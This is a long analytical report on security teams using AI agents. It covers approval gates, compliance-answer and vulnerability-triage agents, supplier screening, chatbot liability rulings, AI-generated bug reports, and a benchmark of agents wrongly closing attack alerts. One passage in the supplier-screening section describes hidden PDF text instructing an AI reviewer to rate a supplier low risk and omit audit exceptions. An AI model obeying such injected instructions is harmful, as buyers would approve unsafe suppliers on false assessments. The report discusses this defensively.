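That would be a weak approval gate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 containment actions and 80 are justified, which matches the precision Bono told the analysts to expect. The analysts confirmed 88% of the correct malicious verdicts, so at the same rates they would approve about 70 justified actions and 11 mistakes. The share of justified actions would rise from 80% to about 87%, still short of the 91% needed for a $2 million shutdown. People deciding whether to shut down a network would presumably take longer than the roughly two minutes these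 analysts spent on each email, but they might not have much longer during an attack.

Frequent requests make people less careful. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably safe. In an Anthropic test, whose figures Hyrax repeats, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. The commands came from coding work, and Anthropic used the results to justify asking users less often. However, practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also describe clicking through familiar requests when they are tired or short of time.

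Analysts at one working SOC did better. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent there that drafted verdicts for analysts to review. In all seven disagreements, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one was a clear error by the agent, which the analyst caught. The agent had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's documentation as if it were on the computer. These cases don't show whether analysts would also catch an attack that the agent had called harmless.

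Rejecting an agent's proposed action should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The approval request should also show which systems the action would affect and how to undo it, preferably using the company's own records rather than the model's description. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans their agent proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

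## Answering customers' security questions and sorting their vulnerability reports

Salesforce's security teams used to answer about 1,500 customer questions a month by searching more than 450 compliance documents. In April 2025, Salesforce announced that an agent now finds the answers in six or seven seconds. Employees pass the answers on to customers, so a person still has a chance to stop a wrong one.

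At that speed, the agent needs less than three hours a month for all 1,500 questions. If an employee spent five minutes comparing each answer with its source, checking would add 125 hours a month. Salesforce doesn't report how long the work took before it used the agent, how carefully employees check the answers, or how many are wrong. An error rate of 1% would mean about 15 wrong answers a month.

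### How an agent finds an answer

Salesforce doesn't describe the agent's design, but systems like this generally search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to a language model, a method called retrieval. The model then doesn't have to rely on its training, which may not have included any of the company's internal documents.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers, often combining this with a keyword search. The model receives the question and the few best-matching passages, and is told to answer only from them. It drafts a reply and cites the passages it used, which an employee can open and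 check.

Suppose a customer asks a company whether it encrypts the backups of its product Harbor Payroll, and who holds the keys. According to the current Harbor Payroll Security Guide, the company encrypts the backups every night and holds the keys. A good answer would be: "Yes. We encrypt Harbor Payroll's backups and hold the keys. Source: Harbor Payroll Security Guide, March 2026, section 4."

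A plausible wrong answer would be: "Yes. We encrypt all backups, and only you hold the keys. Source: Harbor Security Guide, section 4." The company does encrypt all backups, and the cited passage exists, but the passage comes from the guide to Harbor Archive, whose customers do hold their own keys. The two guides use almost the same words, so their embeddings are very similar. An employee who checked only that the passage exists would approve the answer, and the customer would wrongly believe that nobody at the company could read its payroll backups.

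The same question could go wrong in other ways:

| Failure | Reply to the customer | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | Describes an encryption method the company replaced two years ago | Remove old versions from the search |
| Wrong product | Describes who holds the keys for Harbor Archive | Search only the named product's documents |
| No answer in the documents | Assumes that a general promise to encrypt "customer data" covers backups | Let the agent pass the question to a specialist |
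| Confidential detail | Answers correctly, but adds an unfixed weakness from an internal audit | Search only documents this customer may see |

Brad Arkin, Salesforce's chief trust officer, says employees get "service-specific answers from the most current documentation". That would deal with the first two failures, but Salesforce gives no test results to support his claim.

A question with no answer in the documents is harder to handle, because a search for the closest passages always returns something. The model then has to distinguish a passage on a related subject from one that answers the question. Filtering confidential details out of the search results is safer than instructing the model not to reveal them, because the model can't repeat a passage it never received.

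### Why a wrong answer can be expensive

A customer may need the answer to decide whether to buy, and if it screens suppliers with a questionnaire, it may keep the answer on file for years. It may also show the answer to its auditor or have it written into the contract as the supplier's promise. If Harbor's customer has promised its own clients that no supplier can read their data, the mistake about the keys means the customer is breaking that promise without knowing it.

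An agent can also repeat a mistake more widely than a person would. An employee who misreads a guide may mislead one customer, but an agent that relies on an outdated guide could mislead every customer who asks about that subject. The company needs to record which passages the agent used for each answer so that it can find and correct every affected answer.

### Liability for a chatbot's statements

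The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot's statements is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But Air Canada's policy ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

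Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A citation therefore may not protect a company if the chatbot's answer is wrong.

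The ruling's reach is limited. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and the National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, commented that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't be written in small claims court. Moffatt was a consumer, and his claim depended on whether it was reasonable for him to rely on the chatbot. A court might expect a large company with its own security team and lawyers to do more checking. A contract between two companies may also exclude liability for statements made outside it. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't settle whether such terms would protect a company.

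In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot had answered yes when asked whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court treated it as a technical tool under the company's control, partly because Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist.

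The case also seems to have involved a retrieval failure. According to Aesthetify, the chatbot drew only on the company's own material, such as its website and FAQ, and nobody disputed that this material made no false claims about the directors. But the website had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the company. The chatbot may have attached their qualifications to the directors, much as the Harbor agent attached one product's keys to another, though the court didn't establish the cause.

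The law firm article *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The Hamm ruling supports this more than *Moffatt* does, since the Canadian tribunal found the airline careless. But the Hamm court allowed an appeal, and its case concerned misleading advertising to consumers. Later the same month, a Munich court (LG München I, 2026) held a search engine's operator directly responsible for false statements about companies in its AI-generated summaries.

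In June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. A California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

None of these cases involved answers to a business customer's security questions. Air Canada's defence would also help Salesforce less, because Salesforce's own employees pass the agent's answers on to customers.

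### From a messy report to a recommendation

Customers and outside researchers also send Salesforce reports of vulnerabilities, which are software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *Scaling Trust* (McCracken and Devgon, April 2026) describes an agent that sorts these reports.

The reports arrive as PDFs, spreadsheets and the output of security tools. Many used to come by email without the steps needed to reproduce the problem, so analysts had to write back for them before starting. Salesforce replaced the emails with a web form that requires this information. The agent extracts the relevant details from the report and identifies which product it concerns. Early versions of the agent often lacked this product context, which made their recommendations less accurate.

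The agent then compares the report with what Salesforce knows about that product and recommends whether to treat the finding as a real vulnerability or as expected behaviour. For example, a customer's scanning tool might report that anyone can open a page without logging in. This would be a serious vulnerability if the page contained customer records, but expected behaviour if it were a public help page. The agent drafts a response and posts its analysis in Slack, flagging cases where its confidence is low. A security engineer makes the final decision and can give feedback on the recommendation.

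If an engineer wrongly accepts a verdict of "expected behaviour", the weakness stays open. However, the person who reported it gets a reply and can object, whereas nobody outside the team is likely to question a wrongly closed alert.

### What the 30% and the 90% measure

Salesforce received 30% more reports over one year and still met its response deadlines without adding staff. If the engineers spent the same total time on reports as before, the average time per report fell by about 23% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). Some of this reduction probably came from the web form, which removed much of the correspondence, rather than from the agent.

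McCracken and Devgon also report over 90% accuracy in initial triage, but they don't say what they measured it against. They may have compared the agent's recommendations with the engineers' final decisions. If the engineers had already seen those recommendations, some of the agreement could come from engineers accepting the agent's mistakes, as many analysts did in Bono's phishing trial. It is also unclear whether a report counts as correctly triaged if the agent got the verdict right but the product wrong.

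The share of real vulnerabilities among the reports matters too. In *The pressure*, Stenberg gives figures for curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, which Stenberg founded and still helps to lead. Curl's security team confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received in earlier years but fewer than 5% in 2025, so an agent that rejected every report in 2025 would have been right more than 95% of the time. The 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how many real vulnerabilities the agent recognised, as is SATA's 95% agreement with analysts.

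### Reports written by machines

Much of the fall at curl came from reports that people generated with AI and sent in without checking. Stenberg (2026) debunks one of these in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October. The report named a function that doesn't exist and included an invented debugging session for a crash that doesn't happen. Disproving such reports can take a long time, and the team gains nothing from it.

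Curl started a bug bounty in 2019 and paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project's maintainers ended the payments on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to send invented reports.

The invented reports then largely stopped, but the workload grew. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, no longer considered invented reports a problem, although curl was receiving about twice as many reports overall as in 2025. Ending the payments may have helped, but the improvement began only in March, and AI tools were also getting better at finding faults. Later in the spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were long and detailed.

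On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" were not valid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused new reports because of the volume of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Both programmes paid for reports, which curl no longer did. This fits Stenberg's view that money attracts bad reports, but payment can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise before curl ended its bounty.

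Generating reports costs far less than checking them. Stenberg cites an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

A triage agent could reduce this burden. Ordinary software can easily expose some invented reports by checking whether the named function exists or running the reported attack in an isolated copy of the program. Salesforce's web form is a weaker filter, because a language model can fill in every required field with convincing but false details. McCracken and Devgon attribute their rise in reports to a growing number of customers and don't mention machine-written reports, so their results don't show how well the agent handles such reports.

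Accurate reports can be harder to sort than invented ones. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a genuine fault that an attacker couldn't use. In one batch of 45 AI findings, 36 were bugs of this kind and only about five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks AI tools are very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they affect security. Salesforce's agent has to make a similar judgment when it separates vulnerabilities from expected behaviour. Its detailed information about Salesforce's products gives it an advantage, but an engineer still needs to examine the reasons for its recommendations, especially when it recommends rejecting a report.

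## Screening suppliers: what an agent can learn from a questionnaire

Salesforce answers its customers' security questions and asks similar questions of its own suppliers. A supplier that stores a company's data or connects to its systems gives attackers another way in, so security teams try to find out how well the supplier protects itself before the company signs a contract.

### From ranking to monitoring

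A large company may have hundreds of suppliers and can't examine them all equally closely, so it usually ranks them by the access they will get. An office furniture supplier may need only a quick check, but a supplier whose chatbot can read customer records needs a thorough one, even if the chatbot is cheap and seems unimportant.

The supplier then fills in a questionnaire and sends evidence, often a SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that only accountants can carry out the examination behind such a report. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but many reports leave out some of these. A Type II report also gives results from testing whether the supplier's controls worked over a period, such as six months.

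The security team compares the answers with the evidence, asks follow-up questions and decides whether to approve the supplier. It may add conditions to the contract, such as a deadline for reporting breaches or a right to audit the supplier. After the supplier starts work, the team should collect each new audit report and monitor how the supplier uses its access.

### Salesforce's screening agent

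Salesforce has an agent that evaluates and summarises more than 100 supplier questionnaires a month. An engineer reviews each assessment and can follow up on anything that needs more attention. According to Arkin, the agent saves 30% of engineers' time by reviewing the initial material.

Salesforce doesn't say how it measured the 30% saving, or whether it applies to all the work on a supplier or only to the first reading. If it applies to all the work, the same engineers could handle about 43% more suppliers (1 ÷ 0.7). If it applies only to the first reading, and that is 40% of the work, the total saving is 12% and they could handle about 14% more. Salesforce also says the agent benefits 300 to 500 employees a month, or up to five per questionnaire, so that count probably includes colleagues who are waiting to use a new supplier.

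Salesforce also doesn't say whether the engineer reads the original questionnaire or mainly the agent's summary, which could omit something important. The company doesn't say how many weak answers the agent misses.

### One supplier's file

Salesforce hasn't published how its agent compares documents, but an invented example shows what such an agent could do. Suppose a company called Tidewell wants to supply a chatbot, Tidewell Chat, that will read the buyer's customer records. In March 2026, Tidewell returns the completed questionnaire with a SOC 2 Type II report.

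The agent first splits Tidewell's answers into separate claims, because an answer such as "we encrypt backups and test them monthly" could be half right. It then searches the audit report and decides whether the report supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it. It gives page numbers so the engineer can check. Ordinary code can compare the dates.

| Claim in the questionnaire | Content of the audit report | Gap for the engineer |
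|---|---|---|
| An auditor has examined Tidewell Chat | Covers another product, Tidewell Helpdesk | No audit of the product on offer |
| The audit is up to date | Tests ran from April to September 2025 | Five months without tests |
| Staff who leave lose their access within a day | 3 of 25 leavers still had access after a week | The documents disagree |
| The incident response plan works | The auditor couldn't test it because there were no incidents | No evidence either way |
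| Tidewell encrypts customers' access tokens | Nothing on this subject | Ask for evidence |

An agent suits this work because the documents are long and a tired reader could easily miss that the report covers the wrong product. The third row is an exception, a case where the auditor found that a control had not worked as described. The engineer would want to know why those three people kept their access and what Tidewell has changed since.

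The agent also needs to know who wrote each passage. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account by a customer of a compliance company, describes the usual layout of a SOC 2 report. The third section is the supplier's own description of its systems, and the fourth contains the auditor's tests and conclusions. If the agent found a promise to encrypt tokens in the third section and marked the claim as supported, it would only have checked Tidewell's claim against Tidewell's own description.

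Published tests of language models on this kind of work seem scarce. The closest is *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), in which several models act as a security analyst at a medium-sized company and rate the risk each business partner poses on a scale of 0 to 10. The task uses the CIS Controls, a published list of security measures. Even very good ratings wouldn't show that a model can find the one passage in a long audit report that undermines a questionnaire answer, which is much of the Tidewell task.

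*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) is less closely related because it concerns forestry machines. Twelve safety and cybersecurity experts examined a risk assessment written by a customised version of Meta's Llama model. None rated it trustworthy, and six said they would not trust it because of inaccuracies, inconsistencies and missing information. Newer models would probably do better. The model also had to write a whole assessment, which is harder to check than a list of discrepancies with page numbers.

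### Documents that agree but aren't true

Every check in the Tidewell example compares one document with another. A disagreement means at least one is wrong or incomplete, but documents that agree could both be wrong. Suppose Tidewell's head of security told the auditor that leavers lose their access within a day, and the auditor wrote this down without examining any accounts. The questionnaire and the audit report would agree because both answers came from the same person. Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed or heavily automated examinations may rely too much on the client's word.

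The largest recent dispute over false compliance reports concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for audits. In March 2026 DeepDelver accused Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that auditors approved without real checks. The accusation relies partly on leaked drafts. Of 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on the client's computers. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test incident handling because the client had had no security incidents, and the same word was missing from that statement each time. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its company.

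Delve denies the allegations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, calls them a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and says an attacker stole the data for a smear campaign. He also argues that every compliance platform uses policy templates. But he admits that Delve "fell short" of its own standards as it grew, and says the company has removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free repeat audits and stopped any automation that interacts with audits.

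The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on the allegations.

Even if the allegations about Delve are true, an individual customer's security may be sound. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a statement by Scape, one of Delve's customers, says that Scape's controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the only doubt is whether Delve verified them properly. Scape has an interest in saying this, but it could be right. If a compliance report is unreliable, the buyer can't tell from it whether the supplier is secure.

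Accountants had raised concerns about mass-produced reports before the Delve accusations. In February 2026 Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheaper auditors, but the profession's standards body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), has since told accountants who review other firms' work that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who suspect a problem should compare several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An examination that ignores the client's particular risks breaches professional standards.

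A large buyer could do the same. An engineer reading Tidewell's file sees one report, but a company that screens 100 suppliers a month soon has hundreds, and ordinary software can search them for matching text. Matches in standard policy wording mean little, but the same unusual grammatical mistake in the test results of 20 unrelated suppliers would be a good reason to contact the auditor. This method will probably become less effective because a language model can reword each report at almost no cost.

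By comparing two sections of a single report, the agent could also have caught one of the problems that DeepDelver alleges. One client's system description said the audit covered all five categories, from security to privacy, but the section with the auditor's tests covered only security.

A well-written fabricated report would be harder to catch. Tidewell's honest report led to a flag because the auditor had found three leavers who still had access. A fabricated report could say that all 25 leavers had lost access on time, and the agent would have nothing to flag. A team that ranked suppliers by their number of flags could favour the dishonest ones.

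Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends follow-up questions if a report has an unclear scope, thin testing or conclusions that are hard to trace to evidence. The accounting firm also advises companies to check an auditor's licence, independence and peer review results before hiring it. A screening agent could look up some of this in outside records, which are better evidence than another document from the supplier.

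### What a questionnaire could have revealed about Drift

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies through a supplier, the sales software company Salesloft. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, and many customers had linked it to the Salesforce systems where they kept customer records. Drift connected to those systems with access tokens, which let one program use another without a password.

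*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, reports that attackers were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers used them from 8 to 18 August. In each system, the attackers counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software, because the tokens were valid.

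Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst as saying the company knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Another analyst explained that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

Buyers could have used a questionnaire to ask how Salesloft stored its customers' tokens and whether one break-in would expose them all. Accurate answers would have shown them how much damage a theft could do. But a questionnaire from before March 2025 couldn't have revealed the break-in, which hadn't happened yet. One from July would probably have missed it too, since Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day. Even then, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that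 anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025).

Limits on access would have helped regardless of what Salesloft knew. If a customer's token could read sales contacts but not support cases, the attackers could not have used it to collect passwords that people had pasted into those cases. A customer could also have accepted the token only from Salesloft's own network addresses. Larsen and colleagues list 20 attacker addresses, and this rule would have blocked the 18 that belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. One of the other two belonged to Amazon Web Services, so a looser rule that accepted all of a cloud provider's addresses might have let it through.

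Monitoring could have exposed the theft while it was happening. The attackers deleted records of their searches, but the logs survived. A chatbot's account suddenly counting every customer record from an anonymous address is highly unusual, and one of the attackers' programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A triage agent reading those logs in August would have had a much better chance of catching the attack than a screening agent reading Salesloft's questionnaire in January.

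The buyer also needs a list of every connection it has given a supplier. Early advice suggested that only companies that had linked Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues warned customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen, because the attackers had also used Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The supplier's answers may leave out connections that the buyer's employees added later, but a screening agent could keep the list up to date if it had access to the buyer's system settings.

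### Agents on both sides

If two companies with agents like Salesforce's do business, one agent may write the questionnaire answers and the other may read them, with a person approving the result at each company. Suppliers already automate much of the writing. Kaushik, defending Delve's technology, says even the anonymous critic acknowledged that the technology had automated 70% of a security questionnaire.

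This could save both companies much retyping and give customers more consistent answers. But the supplier's agent usually writes from policies and earlier answers, and the buyer's agent may check its replies against the same policies. Neither agent has looked at the supplier's systems. DeepDelver admits having worked for a company that adopted Delve's standard policies despite knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. An agent answering from such policies would cite them correctly but make false claims, and the buyer's agent would find that the answers matched the policies. If both agents use similar models, they may also make the same mistake, such as treating a plan to encrypt data as proof that the company already does.

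Questionnaires may also get longer when answers take little effort to write and read. A buyer whose agent can read 500 answers as easily as 50 has little reason to ask only 50, and the supplier then has more reason to let its agent write them. The extra answers may add little information. A vague reply from an engineer can suggest that a control doesn't exist, but an agent can write a confident reply whether or not it does.

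A buyer learns more from evidence the supplier's agent can't produce just by writing it. The buyer could get the audit report directly from the auditor, or ask Tidewell to remove a test account during a video call and show that the account no longer works. These checks take people's time, so the buyer could sensibly use the hours its own agent saves to do them for the suppliers with the most access.

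A supplier's document can also contain instructions for the buyer's agent. For example, a PDF could include white text on a white background telling any AI reviewer to rate the supplier as low risk and leave out the audit exceptions. The engineer wouldn't see these instructions, but software that extracts the file's text would pass them to the model. The section on attacks through logs and alerts covers how often such prompt injections succeed.

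The possible damage again depends on the agent's authority, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes as a factor in its risk model. An agent that can approve suppliers might give Tidewell access to customer records, and one that can search other suppliers' files and send email might leak their confidential audit reports.

The buyer can reduce the danger by giving the agent one supplier's file at a time and no way to send messages. Software can also compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page and report anything hidden. A supplier has more to lose from hiding text than an anonymous attacker does, because the supplier's name is on the file and the buyer can keep a copy. That deterrent doesn't apply if someone else has broken into the supplier's systems and altered the document.

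### Who is responsible under EU law

Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the European Union must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 28 of the European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022) makes them "fully responsible" at all times for meeting their obligations, even when they use outside technology services. They should manage each supplier in proportion to the risk, which fits the practice of ranking suppliers first. For services that support critical or important functions, more detailed rules from the European Union (2024) require a financial company's policy to cover the whole life of the contract, including risk assessment, due diligence and approval.

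The EU's insurance and pensions regulator, EIOPA, has confirmed that a financial company can't pass these duties on. Its *3501* (2026) answers a question about a telecoms supplier that was already subject to another EU security law and doubted whether it had to accept DORA's contract terms. EIOPA replied that the financial company must still get compliant contracts, regardless of the supplier's status under the other law. It added that other agreements must not limit the company's rights of access and audit. Those rights let the company inspect a supplier instead of relying on documents.

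Under Article 28, a bank can't hand its responsibility to a supplier. The article doesn't mention AI agents, but presumably the bank can't hand its responsibility to a program that reads the supplier's answers either. An agent's approval or a clean SOC 2 report would at most be evidence that the bank had done its checks. Companies outside finance may face a similar problem. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them.

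A bank that buys a screening agent as an online service would probably have to screen the seller too. It would have good reason to be thorough, because the agent would hold confidential audit reports on all the bank's other suppliers.

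## A controlled test: how often agents dismiss real attacks

None of the companies in the earlier sections has published how many real attacks its agents close as harmless. Measuring this requires knowing which alerts came from attacks, and a working SOC never knows that for certain. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues described ALERT-BENCH, a test that uses recorded attacks, so they knew which alerts came from them. They tried five common ways of running an agent, and with each one the agent closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

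### How ALERT-BENCH works

The test uses a public collection of company logs with the attackers' actions marked. The researchers replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, a live SIEM whose rules raised alerts on both the attack and routine activity. They labelled an alert as an attack if it matched a marked action and as harmless otherwise. They then sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack.

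An agent starts with a single alert. It can search the SIEM for other alerts from the same rule, computer or period, look up an address or user name, count alerts and look for unusual spikes. Then it must escalate or close the alert and explain why. It never sees the labels, and it has to find the relevant evidence itself.

Most of the attack consisted of scanning a web server. Directory enumeration, in which a program requests a long list of likely page addresses to see which exist, caused 126 alerts. A scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, caused 94. Three alerts came from a scan for network services, and two from the intruder gaining higher privileges on a computer. Most of the harmless alerts were for successful email logins, encrypted connections and generic network warnings.

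All five approaches used the same model, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same tools. Only the procedure differed:

| Approach | Procedure | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five calls, using each result to choose the next | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
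| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Tsegai and colleagues mostly publish rates, so these counts were calculated from them. The simplest approach, Direct-Prompt, did best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt.

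Direct-Prompt missed 40.4% of the attack alerts but still gave the right verdict on 92.6% of all alerts, not far below the 95% agreement that Salesforce reports for SATA.

The five approaches often missed the same attack alerts. All five missed 26 of the 225, compared with about 9 if their misses had been independent. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would still have missed those 26, and it would have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

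### Empty searches

The researchers read the record of every investigation and found that agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. Suppose a scanning program requests a page called "old-admin", gets an error and triggers an alert. An agent that searches for other requests for that page may find none, because the program tried it only once. If the agent searched for the network address the request came from instead, it might find hundreds of similar requests.

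ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. For harmless alerts, finding records changed the share that agents closed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Across the five approaches, agents closed an alert without finding any records 1,148 times. In 211 of those cases (18.4%), the alert was part of the attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert that an agent closed after finding nothing was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

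More searching didn't solve the problem, because it also gave an agent more chances to find nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, they escalated similar numbers, 79 for ReAct and 85 for Direct-Prompt.

These figures show an association but not necessarily a cause, because some attack alerts may be harder both to search for and to recognise. Empty searches also can't explain most of the failures, since 391 of the 602 wrong closures of attack alerts happened after a search had returned something.

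### Self-review

Self-Refine, which has an agent review its own work, changed 95 verdicts. It corrected 16 mistakes and turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 and turning 132 correct ones wrong.

The Self-Refine review made the agents more likely to escalate alerts, and the number of harmless alerts they escalated rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification made them worse at telling attacks from harmless alerts. The number of attack alerts they caught fell from 121 to 67, while the number of harmless alerts they escalated rose from about 16 to 69.

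In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and was reinterpreting what it had already read. Both approaches review a verdict in the same context that produced it, while Slack's Critic works in a separate call. The result is evidence against asking an agent "are you sure?", but it doesn't apply to every kind of review.

### Effort before closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues argue that an agent should investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, because a closed alert may get no further review. None of the five approaches did so consistently. Agents made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one.

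Four of the five also ran fewer searches that returned records before closing an alert than before escalating one. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.68 before closing and 2.55 before escalating. This partly repeats the finding about empty searches, because an agent that finds something suspicious is more likely to escalate. Even so, the agents often had less evidence when they closed an alert, which is the riskier decision.

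### AIDA: one agent proposes and another decides

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid these failures. It has four parts, which share a ledger that they can add to but not overwrite:

- The Strategist decides what to search for and, after at most five tool calls, must propose a verdict and cite its evidence.
- The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches. It records whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed.
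- The Adversary checks the proposed verdict against the evidence. It doesn't see the Strategist's reasoning and can't run searches.
- The Judge weighs the proposal and the challenge. It gives a final verdict or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may close one only with evidence of a harmless explanation or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing, and a search that finds nothing isn't enough.

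In one case, a user logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist proposed that this was an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same record. The Judge agreed with the Adversary and closed the alert, which was harmless.

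On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, or 7 of 225. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which is 230, and 12 of those were harmless. Its F1 score was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. At the Illinois centre, where 13,764 alerts a day reached analysts, AIDA would cost about $1,500 a day, compared with about $220 for Direct-Prompt.

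### Which part of AIDA made the difference

The debate between agents is AIDA's most distinctive feature, but it didn't reduce the number of missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. Without these reversals, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts instead of 12, but missed the same 7 attack alerts. The Judge never ordered a second round when the agents used GPT-4.1.

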